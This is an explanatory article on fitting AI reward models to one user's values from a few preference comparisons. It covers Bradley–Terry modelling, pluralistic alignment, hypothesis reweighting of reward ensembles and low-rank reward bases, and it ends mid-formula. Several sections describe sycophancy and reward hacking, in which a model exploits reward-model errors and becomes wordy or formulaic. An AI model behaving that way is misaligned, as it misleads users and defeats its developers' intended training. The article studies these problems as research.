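# Personalising AI systems to an individual user's values from a few preference comparisons

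## What it means to fit an AI system to one person's values

Personalisation from preference comparisons adapts an AI system, usually a chatbot, to a single user. The user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After a few picks, the system adjusts its estimate of what that user wants. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) adapts a system this way from one to five labelled examples, and presents the method as a remedy for models that fail to capture individual users' values. The word "values" is ambitious here, because a system might correctly predict a user's sixth pick and still have no usable account of what the user cares about. If the first five picks show mainly that the user enjoys praise, the system may start to praise the user.

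A student asks an assistant for comments on five drafts of an application essay. Each time, the assistant shows her two replies. One praises the draft and suggests some changes of wording, and the other points out that the argument in the third paragraph does not hold. She picks the praise four times out of five. She may value encouragement. She may prefer short replies, if the praising ones happened to be shorter. She may have read the criticism carefully and thought it wrong, and on one or two drafts she may have been right. Each of these explanations is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what the user cares about, and they all fit the four picks equally well. They predict different preferences only in new cases, such as when the assistant has to choose between a long, warm reply and a short, blunt one.

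### Comparisons and reward models

A preference comparison is one person's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers rely on comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators make many comparisons and developers fit a reward model to them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses people are more likely to like. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design as the default.

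To get from scores to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every response's reward doesn't change them, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of the alternatives.

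Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. If the student picked the praise and the model scored it one point higher than the other response, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scored it one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the penalty keeps growing as the praise's score falls further below the other response's.

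The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as noise. If the reward gap between praise and criticism is the same for all five drafts, the best fit to a student who picks praise four times out of five is a gap of about 1.4 points in favour of praise, and the fifth pick is treated as a slip. But the student may have had a reason to choose criticism that time, such as a deadline the next morning. A reward model can account for that reason only if something in the prompt or the responses distinguishes that draft from the others.

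Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. They can train the language model against it, raising the probability of high-scoring responses while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised case in which the trained model's probability for each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β at 10, a gap of half a point in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by about 150, so a small error in the reward can make the model choose the wrong one almost every time. Developers can instead use best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This suits personalisation because the language model doesn't change, so one model can serve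 many users with a different scoring rule for each.

### Two users with opposite tastes

Most RLHF work assumes that people's preferences are similar enough for a single reward model to represent them, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. This assumption can fail with only two users. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the example of User A, who prefers a formal answer to a casual one, and User B, who prefers the reverse, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*.

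Suppose A scores the formal answer two points above the alternative and B scores it two points below, so that A picks it 88% of the time and B picks it 12% of the time. If both contribute equally many comparisons, the formal answer wins half of them. Only a gap of zero gives a 50% win rate, so the pooled reward model gives both answers the same score, even though each user prefers one of them. Best-of-N then chooses between the two at random. Collecting more comparisons from A and B does not help, because it only makes the 50% estimate more precise.

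Unequal groups produce a different and arguably worse result. If 60% of users always pick the formal answer and 40% always pick the casual one, the pooled gap is about 0.4, which corresponds to a mild, inconsistent preference for formality that no user has. Best-of-N then returns the formal answer whenever it chooses between the two, so 40% of users always get the answer they like less.

Annotators can disagree because someone made a mistake or because they have different preferences. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about smartphones. If the question is which company is the biggest, an annotator who disagrees with the rest has probably made a mistake, and pooling the annotations averages it out. For the question of which company is best at making phones, they imagine three answers, which are Samsung, Apple for its design, and "it depends on what the buyer cares about".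 One group of users ranks "it depends" first, Apple second and Samsung last, and the other group ranks them in reverse. If the groups are the same size, each answer is preferred to each of the others half the time, and a model fitted to the pooled data gives all three the same score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, for larger sets of answers, pooled Bradley–Terry learning aggregates hidden differences between people by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give the same theorem for an ideal case with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward, so the effect does not come from having too few comparisons. They explain that the rule favours answers to which no group strongly objects over answers that some people love and others hate. That may be sensible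 for a public notice, but it tends to give a user who belongs to one of the groups a bland answer.

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to design AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) objects that fitting to the average treats human variation as noise when it is signal. The paper defines three forms of pluralism in a model.

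Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an Overton-pluralistic model would lay out several positions. Somebody still has to decide which answers to include, and a poor choice produces false balance.

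A steerable model takes a prompt and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and gives a response that faithfully reflects the attribute. For example, a model steered towards utilitarianism answers the question about meat as a utilitarian would.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. If 30% of a country's adults think eating meat is wrong, about 30% of the model's answers express that view. Researchers who want to pilot a survey on a simulated population need this, but it is of little use to one person who asks one question and gets a single answer drawn at random.

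Fitting a system to one user is a case of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation this way, and Sorensen and colleagues list customisation among the important applications of steerable models. In the simplest case, somebody names the attribute to steer by, but here the system has to infer the student's attribute from her picks before it can steer by it. One method is to give more weight to the members of an ensemble of reward models that best predict her picks. If the system infers the wrong attribute, even perfect steering will not fit it to her values.

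It is also harder to check whether the response is faithful. A philosopher can judge whether an answer is properly utilitarian, but for the student, one first has to settle what the answer should be faithful to. The common measure is held-out accuracy, the share of a user's comparisons, kept out of the fitting, that the reward model predicts correctly. This tests faithfulness to her picks. Lee, Kweon and colleagues, for example, use this kind of pairwise accuracy as their primary measure.

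### Choices, stated preferences and values

Different fields use the word "preference" in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), no treatment yet meets the needs of moral philosophy, decision theory and economics together. For personalisation, it helps to distinguish three things.

A choice is something a person does, as when the student copies the flattering comments into her notes and closes the critical ones unread. A stated preference is what she picks or reports when asked. This includes her answers to comparisons, since the system asks for them, and statements like "please be tough on this draft". A value is something she would, on reflection, endorse as worth caring about. For example, becoming a better writer is one of her values if she would still say she wants it after seeing how a month of each kind of feedback had affected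 her essays.

This student's stated preferences conflict, because she favours praise in her comparisons but asks for criticism in her instruction. A reward model trained only on the comparisons will probably predict the sixth one correctly and still fail to capture what she wants from the exercise. Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons will not reveal this failure, because they come from the same student answering the same kind of question in the same frame of mind.

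But if she were close to giving up on writing, she might on reflection endorse encouragement now and criticism later. The same picks would then match her values rather well.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that the differences are significant. Either reply satisfies the student's instruction, "comment on my draft". The critical reply better serves her intention to get the essay into shape, but her revealed preference, which an observer would infer from her behaviour, is for the praise. Gabriel also asks whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person. These might differ for the student if she most needs a night's sleep.

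*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the habit of substituting preferences for values to revealed preference theory in economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes instead that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On this view, a preference is evidence about a value and can serve as a proxy for it, but is not itself what an AI system should aim at. How good a proxy a few quick comparisons can be is disputed.

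### Sycophancy

The other worry about personalisation is that it makes assistants tell people what they want to hear. Earlier definitions of sycophancy mostly focus on agreement with the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a language model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. A measure that simply counts agreement mistakes accurate feedback for sycophancy whenever the user is right, such as when the student's draft is good and the assistant tells her so.

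Sycophancy is better defined as agreeing with or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, so a model can affirm valid claims and respect genuine preferences without being sycophantic. The paper uses a separate term, inappropriate pushback, for strongly challenging a sound claim. It also separates religious and value-based claims from empirical ones, so that a grader does not have to mark a user's faith as true or false.

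Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn a similar idea into a test with three required conditions. First, the user gives a cue by expressing a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. Second, the response shifts towards that cue. Third, the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, honest expression of uncertainty and mention of relevant alternatives. A friendly tone does not meet the second condition, and warmth or agreement alone does not meet the third.

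If the student writes, "I think this is my best draft yet", but the third paragraph contradicts the first, a reply that calls the essay wonderful and tells her to submit it meets all three conditions. A reply that praises her much better opening and then explains the contradiction doesn't meet them, however kind its wording. Plain agreement doesn't meet them either if the draft has no such flaw and really is her best.

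*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower definition of sycophancy. The user's claim must be factually wrong, and the model must have given the right answer when prompted neutrally, so that errors from ignorance don't count. This criterion suits laboratory tests, but most of what people ask of a personal assistant is closer to essay feedback, which has no answer key, than to a quiz. The wider definition of Li and colleagues covers such cases, but it relies on judgments about which annotators may disagree.

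In a personalised system, the cue need not appear in the conversation. Li and colleagues allow for implicit cues, and a record of past comparisons can plausibly act as one that is always present. The student may upload a sixth draft without mentioning its quality and still get praise, because her earlier picks raised the score for praise. A system that has learned she likes short paragraphs and a friendly tone is adapting its style, which is unobjectionable. But if it has learned that she likes to hear that her argument works, its verdict on the third paragraph now depends on who is asking. Four picks of replies that were both friendlier and more approving are consistent with either preference.

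## Reweighting an ensemble of reward models

Hypothesis Reweighting, or HyRe, adapts a reward model to one user without retraining it. A developer first trains many reward models together on the same pooled comparisons. Once a new user has compared a few responses, the system checks which of these models would have predicted her choices and gives those models more weight in the final score. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, later retitled *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* and last revised in April 2026. HyRe needs no record of who made which comparison, whereas most other personalisation methods learn from data that identify the user or the group.

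### One network with a hundred heads

Training and running a hundred separate language models would take a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues use a single existing reward model with about 2 billion parameters. For each prompt and response, this model computes a final internal state, a long list of numbers. A much smaller network with one hidden layer of 128 units takes the list as input and produces a hundred scores instead of one. Each of these outputs is called a head and can rank responses on its own. The heads add about 550,000 parameters, or 0.03% of the total.

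Training lowers the sum of all the heads' penalties, so every head learns from every comparison. Heads that share a network and fit the same comparisons tend to converge on the same scores, even for responses unlike any in the training data. Lee and colleagues call this ensemble collapse. If all hundred heads rank every pair of responses alike, reweighting them doesn't change the ranking.

They prevent it with prior networks, an idea from Osband and colleagues' 2023 work on epistemic neural networks. Each head's score is the sum of a trainable part and the output of a prior network, whose parameters are set at random and never change. Suppose the training data support a gap of 1 point between two replies. If one head's prior network gives a gap of 4 and another's gives −2, their trainable parts have to learn −3 and +3 to match the data. On a pair unlike any in the training data, the prior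 networks might give gaps of 1 and −1. If the trainable parts still contribute −3 and +3, the totals are −2 and +2, and the two heads choose opposite replies.

A multiplier called the prior scale sets the size of the random part, and Lee and colleagues use a value of 100 for their preference experiments. They also tried penalising heads directly for being similar. In early experiments this penalty could outweigh the training data, leaving the heads diverse but inaccurate. Lee and colleagues give evidence that prior networks work in practice, but no guarantee that they prevent collapse.

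### From mistakes to weights

Let L_k be the number of the user's comparisons on which head k gives the higher score to the response she rejected. The weight of head k is

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

The sum runs over all the heads, so the weights add up to 1. Before the first comparison, every L_k is 0 and all heads have equal weight.

The student from the earlier example picked the praising reply on four drafts and the critical reply on one. A head that always scores praise higher makes one mistake, and a head that always scores criticism higher makes four. Suppose she also picked the shorter reply all five times, so a head that rewards short replies makes no mistakes. Another head rewards replies that quote her essay and makes two. On the sixth draft, the system must choose between a long, warm reply and a short, blunt one. The last column gives each head's reward for the warm reply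 minus its reward for the blunt one.

| Head favours | Mistakes | exp(−L) | Weight | Gap on the sixth draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short replies | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 | −1 |
| Praise | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | +1 |
| Quotations from her essay | 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | +2 |
| Criticism | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −1 |

The final reward is the weighted sum of the heads' rewards. With equal weights, the warm reply scores 0.25 points higher, and with the student's weights, the blunt reply leads by 0.25. The size of the gaps also matters, because the system adds up rewards rather than votes. If the praise head had put the warm reply 3 points ahead instead of 1, the warm reply would have won, even though that head would have made the same mistakes.

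A single comparison changes the weights only mildly. When one head predicts the pick and another does not, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Suppose one head out of a hundred predicts all five of the student's picks and each of the others misses two. The successful head's weight rises from 1% to about 7%. If it predicts all ten picks after ten comparisons and each of the others misses four, its weight reaches 36%.

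The adapted reward model is therefore usually a blend of many heads. Lee and colleagues measure this with an effective number of heads, the exponential of the entropy of the weights. It equals 100 when a hundred heads have equal weight and 1 when one head has all the weight. In the student's table it is about 2.4 out of 4. They adapted the ensemble to 21 subsets of RewardBench, a collection of preference datasets for testing reward models, treating each subset as a user. After twenty comparisons, the effective number averaged 43 out of 100. It was as high as 76 on a set of programming problems, where the heads mostly agreed, and as low as 22 on a set of deliberately misleading answers.

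HyRe applies one set of weights to all of a user's prompts. To test it on mixed examples, Lee and colleagues combined comparisons from a mathematics dataset with comparisons about harmless questions that sound dangerous. With no mathematics examples, the adapted model got 72.6% of the mathematics comparisons right. When one example in ten was mathematical, it got 98.9% right, and its accuracy on the harmless questions fell by less than two percentage points. But these two tasks do not conflict, so the same heads can be accurate on both. A student who wants blunt corrections in mathematics and gentle comments on essays is a harder case, because one set of weights can serve her only if some heads already score responses differently in the two subjects.

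### The weights as Bayesian beliefs

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new observation. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) extends this to hypotheses that don't assign probabilities to observations. It requires only a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits an observation. The new belief is proportional to the old belief times exp(−loss). If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gave to the observation, exp(−loss) is that probability and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayes. HyRe is the case with equal starting beliefs and a loss of 1 for each mistake.

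The argument for the exponential rule rests on coherence, the requirement that a system end up with the same weights whether it learns from two comparisons one after the other or both at once. The rule meets this requirement because adding two losses multiplies their exponentials. Bissiri and colleagues derive the rule by minimising the average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old beliefs. They prove that coherence requires this penalty to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The student's weights therefore balance fitting her five picks against staying close to an equal weighting.

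Lee and colleagues conclude that this is the only rational way to update. That holds only if one accepts the number of mistakes as the loss, and Bissiri and colleagues leave the scale of the loss open. Counting each mistake as 2 instead of 1 would be just as coherent and would change the log weights twice as fast.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that the resulting weights are beliefs in the ordinary sense only if the loss is a negative log-probability, apart from its scale and a term that is the same for every hypothesis. With any other loss, the weights are instead a decision rule, a reasonable way to hedge across the hypotheses.

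A loss that counts mistakes on two-way choices passes this test. For each head, one of the two possible picks has a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of 1. The exponentials of the negative losses therefore sum to 1 + e^−1 for every head, and dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. HyRe's weights are thus the ones ordinary Bayes would give if we assume that one head is right about the user and that she follows it 73% of the time. If no head is right about her, the weights still rank the heads by their record, but they can't be read as the probability that each head is right.

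### Counted mistakes and likelihoods

Assuming a constant 73% looks crude. A head that puts one reply 5 points ahead is far more confident than one that puts it 0.1 points ahead, and counting mistakes ignores this difference. Using the Bradley–Terry penalty, −log P, as the loss instead would make this an ordinary Bayesian update with each head's own probabilities.

Lee and colleagues compared counting mistakes with the Bradley–Terry penalty on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that an assistant should decline. With equal weights, the ensemble got 58.6% of the comparisons right. After ten examples, it reached 71.3% with counting and 62.3% with the Bradley–Terry penalty. The best weights they could find with access to the test answers gave 76.5%. On two other sets, counting was more accurate by two to three points. With a single example, however, the Bradley–Terry penalty did better on DoNotAnswer,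 at 62.5% compared with 60.8%, but only counting kept improving with further examples.

Their explanation is that the Bradley–Terry penalty has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh all of a head's correct predictions. Suppose a head predicts nine of ten picks correctly with a gap of 3 points each and gets the tenth wrong by 8 points, for a total penalty of 8.4. A second head gives gaps of only 0.1 and is right half the time, for a total penalty of 6.9. The likelihood favours the second head by a factor of more than 4, even though it is only guessing. Counting mistakes instead gives 1 against 5, which favours the first head by a factor of 55. There is little reason to expect small heads trained on pooled data to be well calibrated about a particular user, so it may be wise to ignore their confidence.

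The weights become proportional to exp(−L_k/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly each mistake counts. HyRe uses τ = 1. Under the Bayesian reading, setting τ = 0.5 means assuming that the user's choices match the right head's 88% of the time, and setting τ = 5 means assuming 55%. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10 on ten RewardBench subsets. With twenty examples, accuracy was 92.9% at either extreme and 93.7% at τ = 1. At very low temperatures, a single extra mistake practically eliminates a head, and increasing the number of examples from one to twenty improved accuracy by only 0.02 points.

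The number of heads made more difference than the temperature. Before any adaptation, ensembles of 5, 25 and 100 heads got 89.9%, 92.2% and 92.4% right. Adapting to twenty examples then added about one percentage point at each size. In this test, going from 5 heads to 25 raised accuracy more than twenty comparisons from the user did, and adding heads beyond 50 helped little.

### Choosing which comparison to ask for

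If the system can choose the pairs it shows, it should choose pairs on which the heads disagree. Offering the student a short, praising reply and a long, critical one does not help separate the head that favours short replies from the head that favours praise, because both predict the same pick. Offering a long, warm reply and a short, blunt one does. If she picks the blunt reply, the weight of the head that favours short replies becomes 0.83 and the weight of the head that favours praise becomes 0.11. If she picks the warm one, both become 0.42.

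Lee and colleagues test two formal versions of this idea. One picks the pair for which the weighted ensemble's prediction has the highest entropy, meaning that it is closest to 50%. The other, called BALD, subtracts the average entropy of the individual heads:

BALD = H(Σ_k w_k p_k) − Σ_k w_k H(p_k)

Here p_k is the probability that head k assigns to one of the replies, and H is the entropy. Suppose half the weight belongs to heads that predict a reply with 95% probability and half to heads that give it 5%. The ensemble's prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each head's own entropy is 0.29 bits, so BALD is 0.71. If every head gives 50% for a second pair, the ensemble's entropy is also 1 bit but BALD is 0. The entropy rule rates the two pairs equally, even though the user's answer to the second would provide no evidence about which heads to trust.

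Choosing examples by either rule instead of at random helped only slightly in practice, and not at all with very few examples. On RewardBench, the ensemble initially scored 84.4%. One randomly chosen example raised this to 85.3%, while one example chosen by either rule left it at about 84.3%. After five examples, random choice gave 87.0% and BALD gave 87.1%. With ten or more examples, both rules beat random choice, but by at most about one percentage point.

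Earlier work on language reward models was similarly discouraging. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing training comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares rules for choosing response pairs when building a general training set, with a language model as the judge. Choosing pairs at random raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.278 over the base model. A rule called MaxMin did better, raising it by 0.318, but another called DTS did worse, raising it by 0.224.

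### What the heads represent

Unlike the student's four named heads, real heads are not assigned to values such as honesty or warmth. They start from different random numbers, and each learns its own way of ranking responses where the training data don't settle the order. A weight of 0.66 on head 37 means that this head has predicted the user's picks well, but it doesn't show what she cares about. To find out, somebody would have to study which responses the head ranks highly, and the pattern might not correspond to anything a person would call a value.

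Heads also differ in large part because some are more competent than others. On RewardBench's programming sets, where only one of the two answers is correct, the best head was typically about 80 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Hardly any user prefers code that doesn't work, so when reweighting improves accuracy on such a set, it does so by favouring the heads that judge code well. A user's comparisons can likewise raise a head's weight because the head is competent, without reflecting anything particular to that user.

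The heads might still reflect disagreements between people if the training data contained them. But Lee and colleagues train theirs on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset that its own paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), describes as scaled AI feedback. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models, and that GPT-4 graded each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) describes a common way to turn the grades into comparisons, which is to pair the response with the highest overall score with another chosen at random.

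The labels therefore contain one judge's grades on four criteria that most users would endorse, not the preferences of separate groups who like formal or casual answers. Two heads may disagree because the data hardly cover a kind of response, because GPT-4 graded inconsistently, or because of the random prior networks. The shared network was already a reward model before the heads were attached, so it might also carry traces of other annotators. Still, one cannot treat the hundred heads as a sample of a hundred people. Some may happen to match a particular person's preferences, but only a test with that person could establish this.

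Human labels would not automatically solve this. If most users prefer formal answers and a minority prefers casual ones, every head that fits the pooled data well mildly favours the formal answer, and none represents the minority. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. In a toy classification task with conflicting labellers, a larger prior scale produced heads with sharper boundaries, and the best of these agreed more closely with a held-out labeller. The random part can evidently keep heads from settling on the average, but it is less clear that it would make them differ in the ways people do when the responses are whole essays.

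### Ensembles as a guard against over-optimisation

Researchers first combined reward models to reduce over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, rather than to personalise AI systems. A language model trained against a single reward model can learn to exploit its errors, so that the reward rises while the responses get worse. If several reward models make different errors, a bad response that one of them scores highly should get a low score from the others. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023, based on experiments with synthetic labels, that ensembles are an effective remedy.

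Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more qualified conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining had more errors in common and tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

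Ensembles whose members had different pretraining resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than single models, but neither eliminated the problem. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality still became too wordy, because every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits.

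HyRe's heads share even more than the members of the fine-tuned ensembles did. They have the same pretraining, the same training comparisons and the same final internal state as input. The prior networks also use this state, so no head can distinguish two responses if the state is the same for both. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of linear heads on a shared network were less effective against reward hacking than LoRA ensembles, whose members each have small adjustments inside the network. HyRe's heads are not purely linear, but the finding suggests that using heads that need little compute reduces diversity somewhat.

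Afrin and Shihab give a formula for what shared errors cost. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

Averaging a hundred uncorrelated models cuts the variance to 1% of σ², but if the models have a correlation of 0.5, the variance only falls to about 50% of σ², which is no better than averaging two independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

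They also tested ways of weighting five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The plain average of all five picked better answers than single models did, but no weighting scheme clearly beat it. This is only weak evidence against HyRe, because the small language model that wrote the answers solved just 3% of the problems, and because mathematics problems have the same right answer for everyone, whereas HyRe is meant for cases where the best weights depend on the user.

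Their proof that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by all the models is more relevant to HyRe. Disagreement reveals only the errors on which the models differ. Suppose that every head overrates replies that sound confident. The heads may then all prefer a confident but mistaken reply to a hesitant but accurate one, so a rule that looks for disagreement will skip this pair. If the student sees it anyway and picks the accurate reply, each head's count rises by one. The factor exp(−1) cancels from the top and bottom of the formula, so the weights do not change.

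## Other ways to fit a reward to one user

Unlike HyRe, most methods use a record of who made each comparison, even if only as anonymous rater IDs. This lets developers work out how people differ before a new user arrives. The new user's comparisons then have to determine only a few numbers, but the system can describe her only by the differences already found among earlier raters.

### A shared basis of reward functions

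Three groups published nearly the same design at about the same time in 2025. It starts from e(x, y), the list of numbers a language model computes internally for prompt x and response y. A matrix V turns this list into a few scores, called basis functions, and each user has her own weights for combining them:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

All users share V, and only the weights w_u are specific to user u. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes e(x, y) from an existing reward model, which produces 4,096 numbers for each response. With five basis functions, V reduces the number of weights needed for each user from 4,096 to five.

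The idea comes from recommender systems. In a large table of every user's rating of every film, a few underlying tastes usually explain most of the variation, so the table is roughly the product of two much smaller ones. Nobody can write out such a table for every possible prompt and response, so LoRe computes the basis scores from the text.

Training fits V and all earlier users' weights together to maximise the probability of those users' recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. LoRe averages the loss within each user, so someone who made many comparisons counts no more than someone who made few. For a new user, LoRe keeps V fixed and fits only that user's weights.

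Suppose training has produced two basis functions, and one happens to score praise while the other scores brevity. The student from the earlier sections chose the more praising reply on four drafts and the critical one on the fifth, and all five of her picks were the shorter reply. If each difference is worth one point, her first four picks beat their alternatives by (1, 1) and her fifth by (−1, 1). With weight w₁ on praise and w₂ on brevity, her total penalty is

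4 log(1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂)) + log(1 + e^−(w₂ − w₁))

No finite weights minimise this, because brevity explains all five picks, so a larger w₂ always lowers the penalty. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) adds the term (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to keep the weights small. With β = 1, the best weights are 0.40 for praise and 1.08 for brevity. On the sixth draft, the short, blunt reply then scores 0.68 points higher than the long, warm one, so the model gives a 66% chance that she will pick it. HyRe's weights in the earlier example favoured the same reply.

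LoRe instead requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. w₁ + w₂ is then always 1, so her first four picks don't affect the weights. Her fifth pick alone determines her whole profile, by moving all the weight to brevity.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let the weights take any sign or size. They also adjust the language model that computes e(x, y) during training, then freeze it before adapting to a new user. Fitting that user's weights is then logistic regression, a standard problem without misleading local optima.

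Barreto and colleagues also examine how much data is needed from earlier raters. They prove a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training comparisons and its loss across the whole population. The bound shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√m as the number of raters m grows, but it levels off above zero if only the number of comparisons per rater grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a separately drawn rater. One comparison hardly determines a rater's weights, so developers need more than one from each, but the bound is still a reason to recruit many raters rather than collect many comparisons from a few.

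Recording which user made each choice also seems to matter. When Barreto and colleagues learned the features without this information and then adapted only the final layer, the model predicted simulated users' choices no better than a model with no adaptation. HyRe also learns without user identities but, unlike this baseline, deliberately keeps its heads different. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found no reliable gain on two datasets from real people when they used personal weights instead of a direction shared by everyone.

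### Weights for things a user dislikes

User A prefers formal answers and User B prefers casual ones. Suppose the system has a single basis function φ, which scores formality. If weights can be negative, A can have a weight of +2 and B a weight of −2. These weights reproduce their opposite choices from the earlier example if one answer scores one point higher on φ than the other.

If the weights must be non-negative, B's reward is w_B φ with w_B ≥ 0. However many comparisons B makes, this reward either ranks every pair of answers in the same order as A's reward (if w_B is positive) or ranks all answers equally (if w_B is 0). If the weights must also sum to 1, the only possible weight is 1, so A and B get the same reward.

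A second basis function, −φ, which scores casualness, solves the problem. Weights of w and 1 − w then give a reward of (2w − 1)φ, which can lie anywhere between −φ and +φ. So LoRe can represent opposite tastes, but only if its training produces a basis function for each. Because each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions, if every basis function scores reply X above reply Y, every user's reward does too. HyRe has the same limitation, because its weights are always positive.

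Signed weights can represent the same users with fewer functions. Barreto and colleagues test their method on simulated users who either like or dislike each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs. This gives 8,192 kinds of user, all of which can be represented by 13 functions with signed weights. Non-negative weights would need more functions, up to 26 if every feature had its own opposite.

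But a negative weight can also be a mistake. Suppose the basis functions measure accuracy and style, and a user once picks the less accurate of two replies because it is better written. The regularised fit with β = 1 gives accuracy a weight of −0.34 and style a weight of +0.34. For two equally well-written replies one point apart in accuracy, the system then predicts a 58% probability that she prefers the less accurate one. LoRe's rule would set the weight on accuracy to 0. The reward would then ignore accuracy, which is bad, but it would not favour less accurate replies.

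### Asking the most useful question

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. Its training data must record who made each judgment, and several people must judge replies to the same prompts. PReF arranges the judgments in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of replies. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table by the product of two smaller ones, supplies starting values for the weights and the basis scores, and Bradley–Terry training refines them. Starting from random values often leads to a poor solution, because the weights and the scores are multiplied together and training can get stuck.

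The same reward can also be split into weights and basis functions in more than one way. The student's reward of 0.40 × praise + 1.08 × brevity equals 0.74 × (praise + brevity) + 0.34 × (brevity − praise). A system that learned praise + brevity and brevity − praise as its basis functions would make the same predictions for her, and for everybody else once their weights were converted the same way. A large weight on one basis function therefore doesn't establish that the user cares about a particular thing.

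To decide what to ask a new user, PReF keeps track of how much her picks have revealed so far:

H = Σ_s σ′(wᵀd_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI

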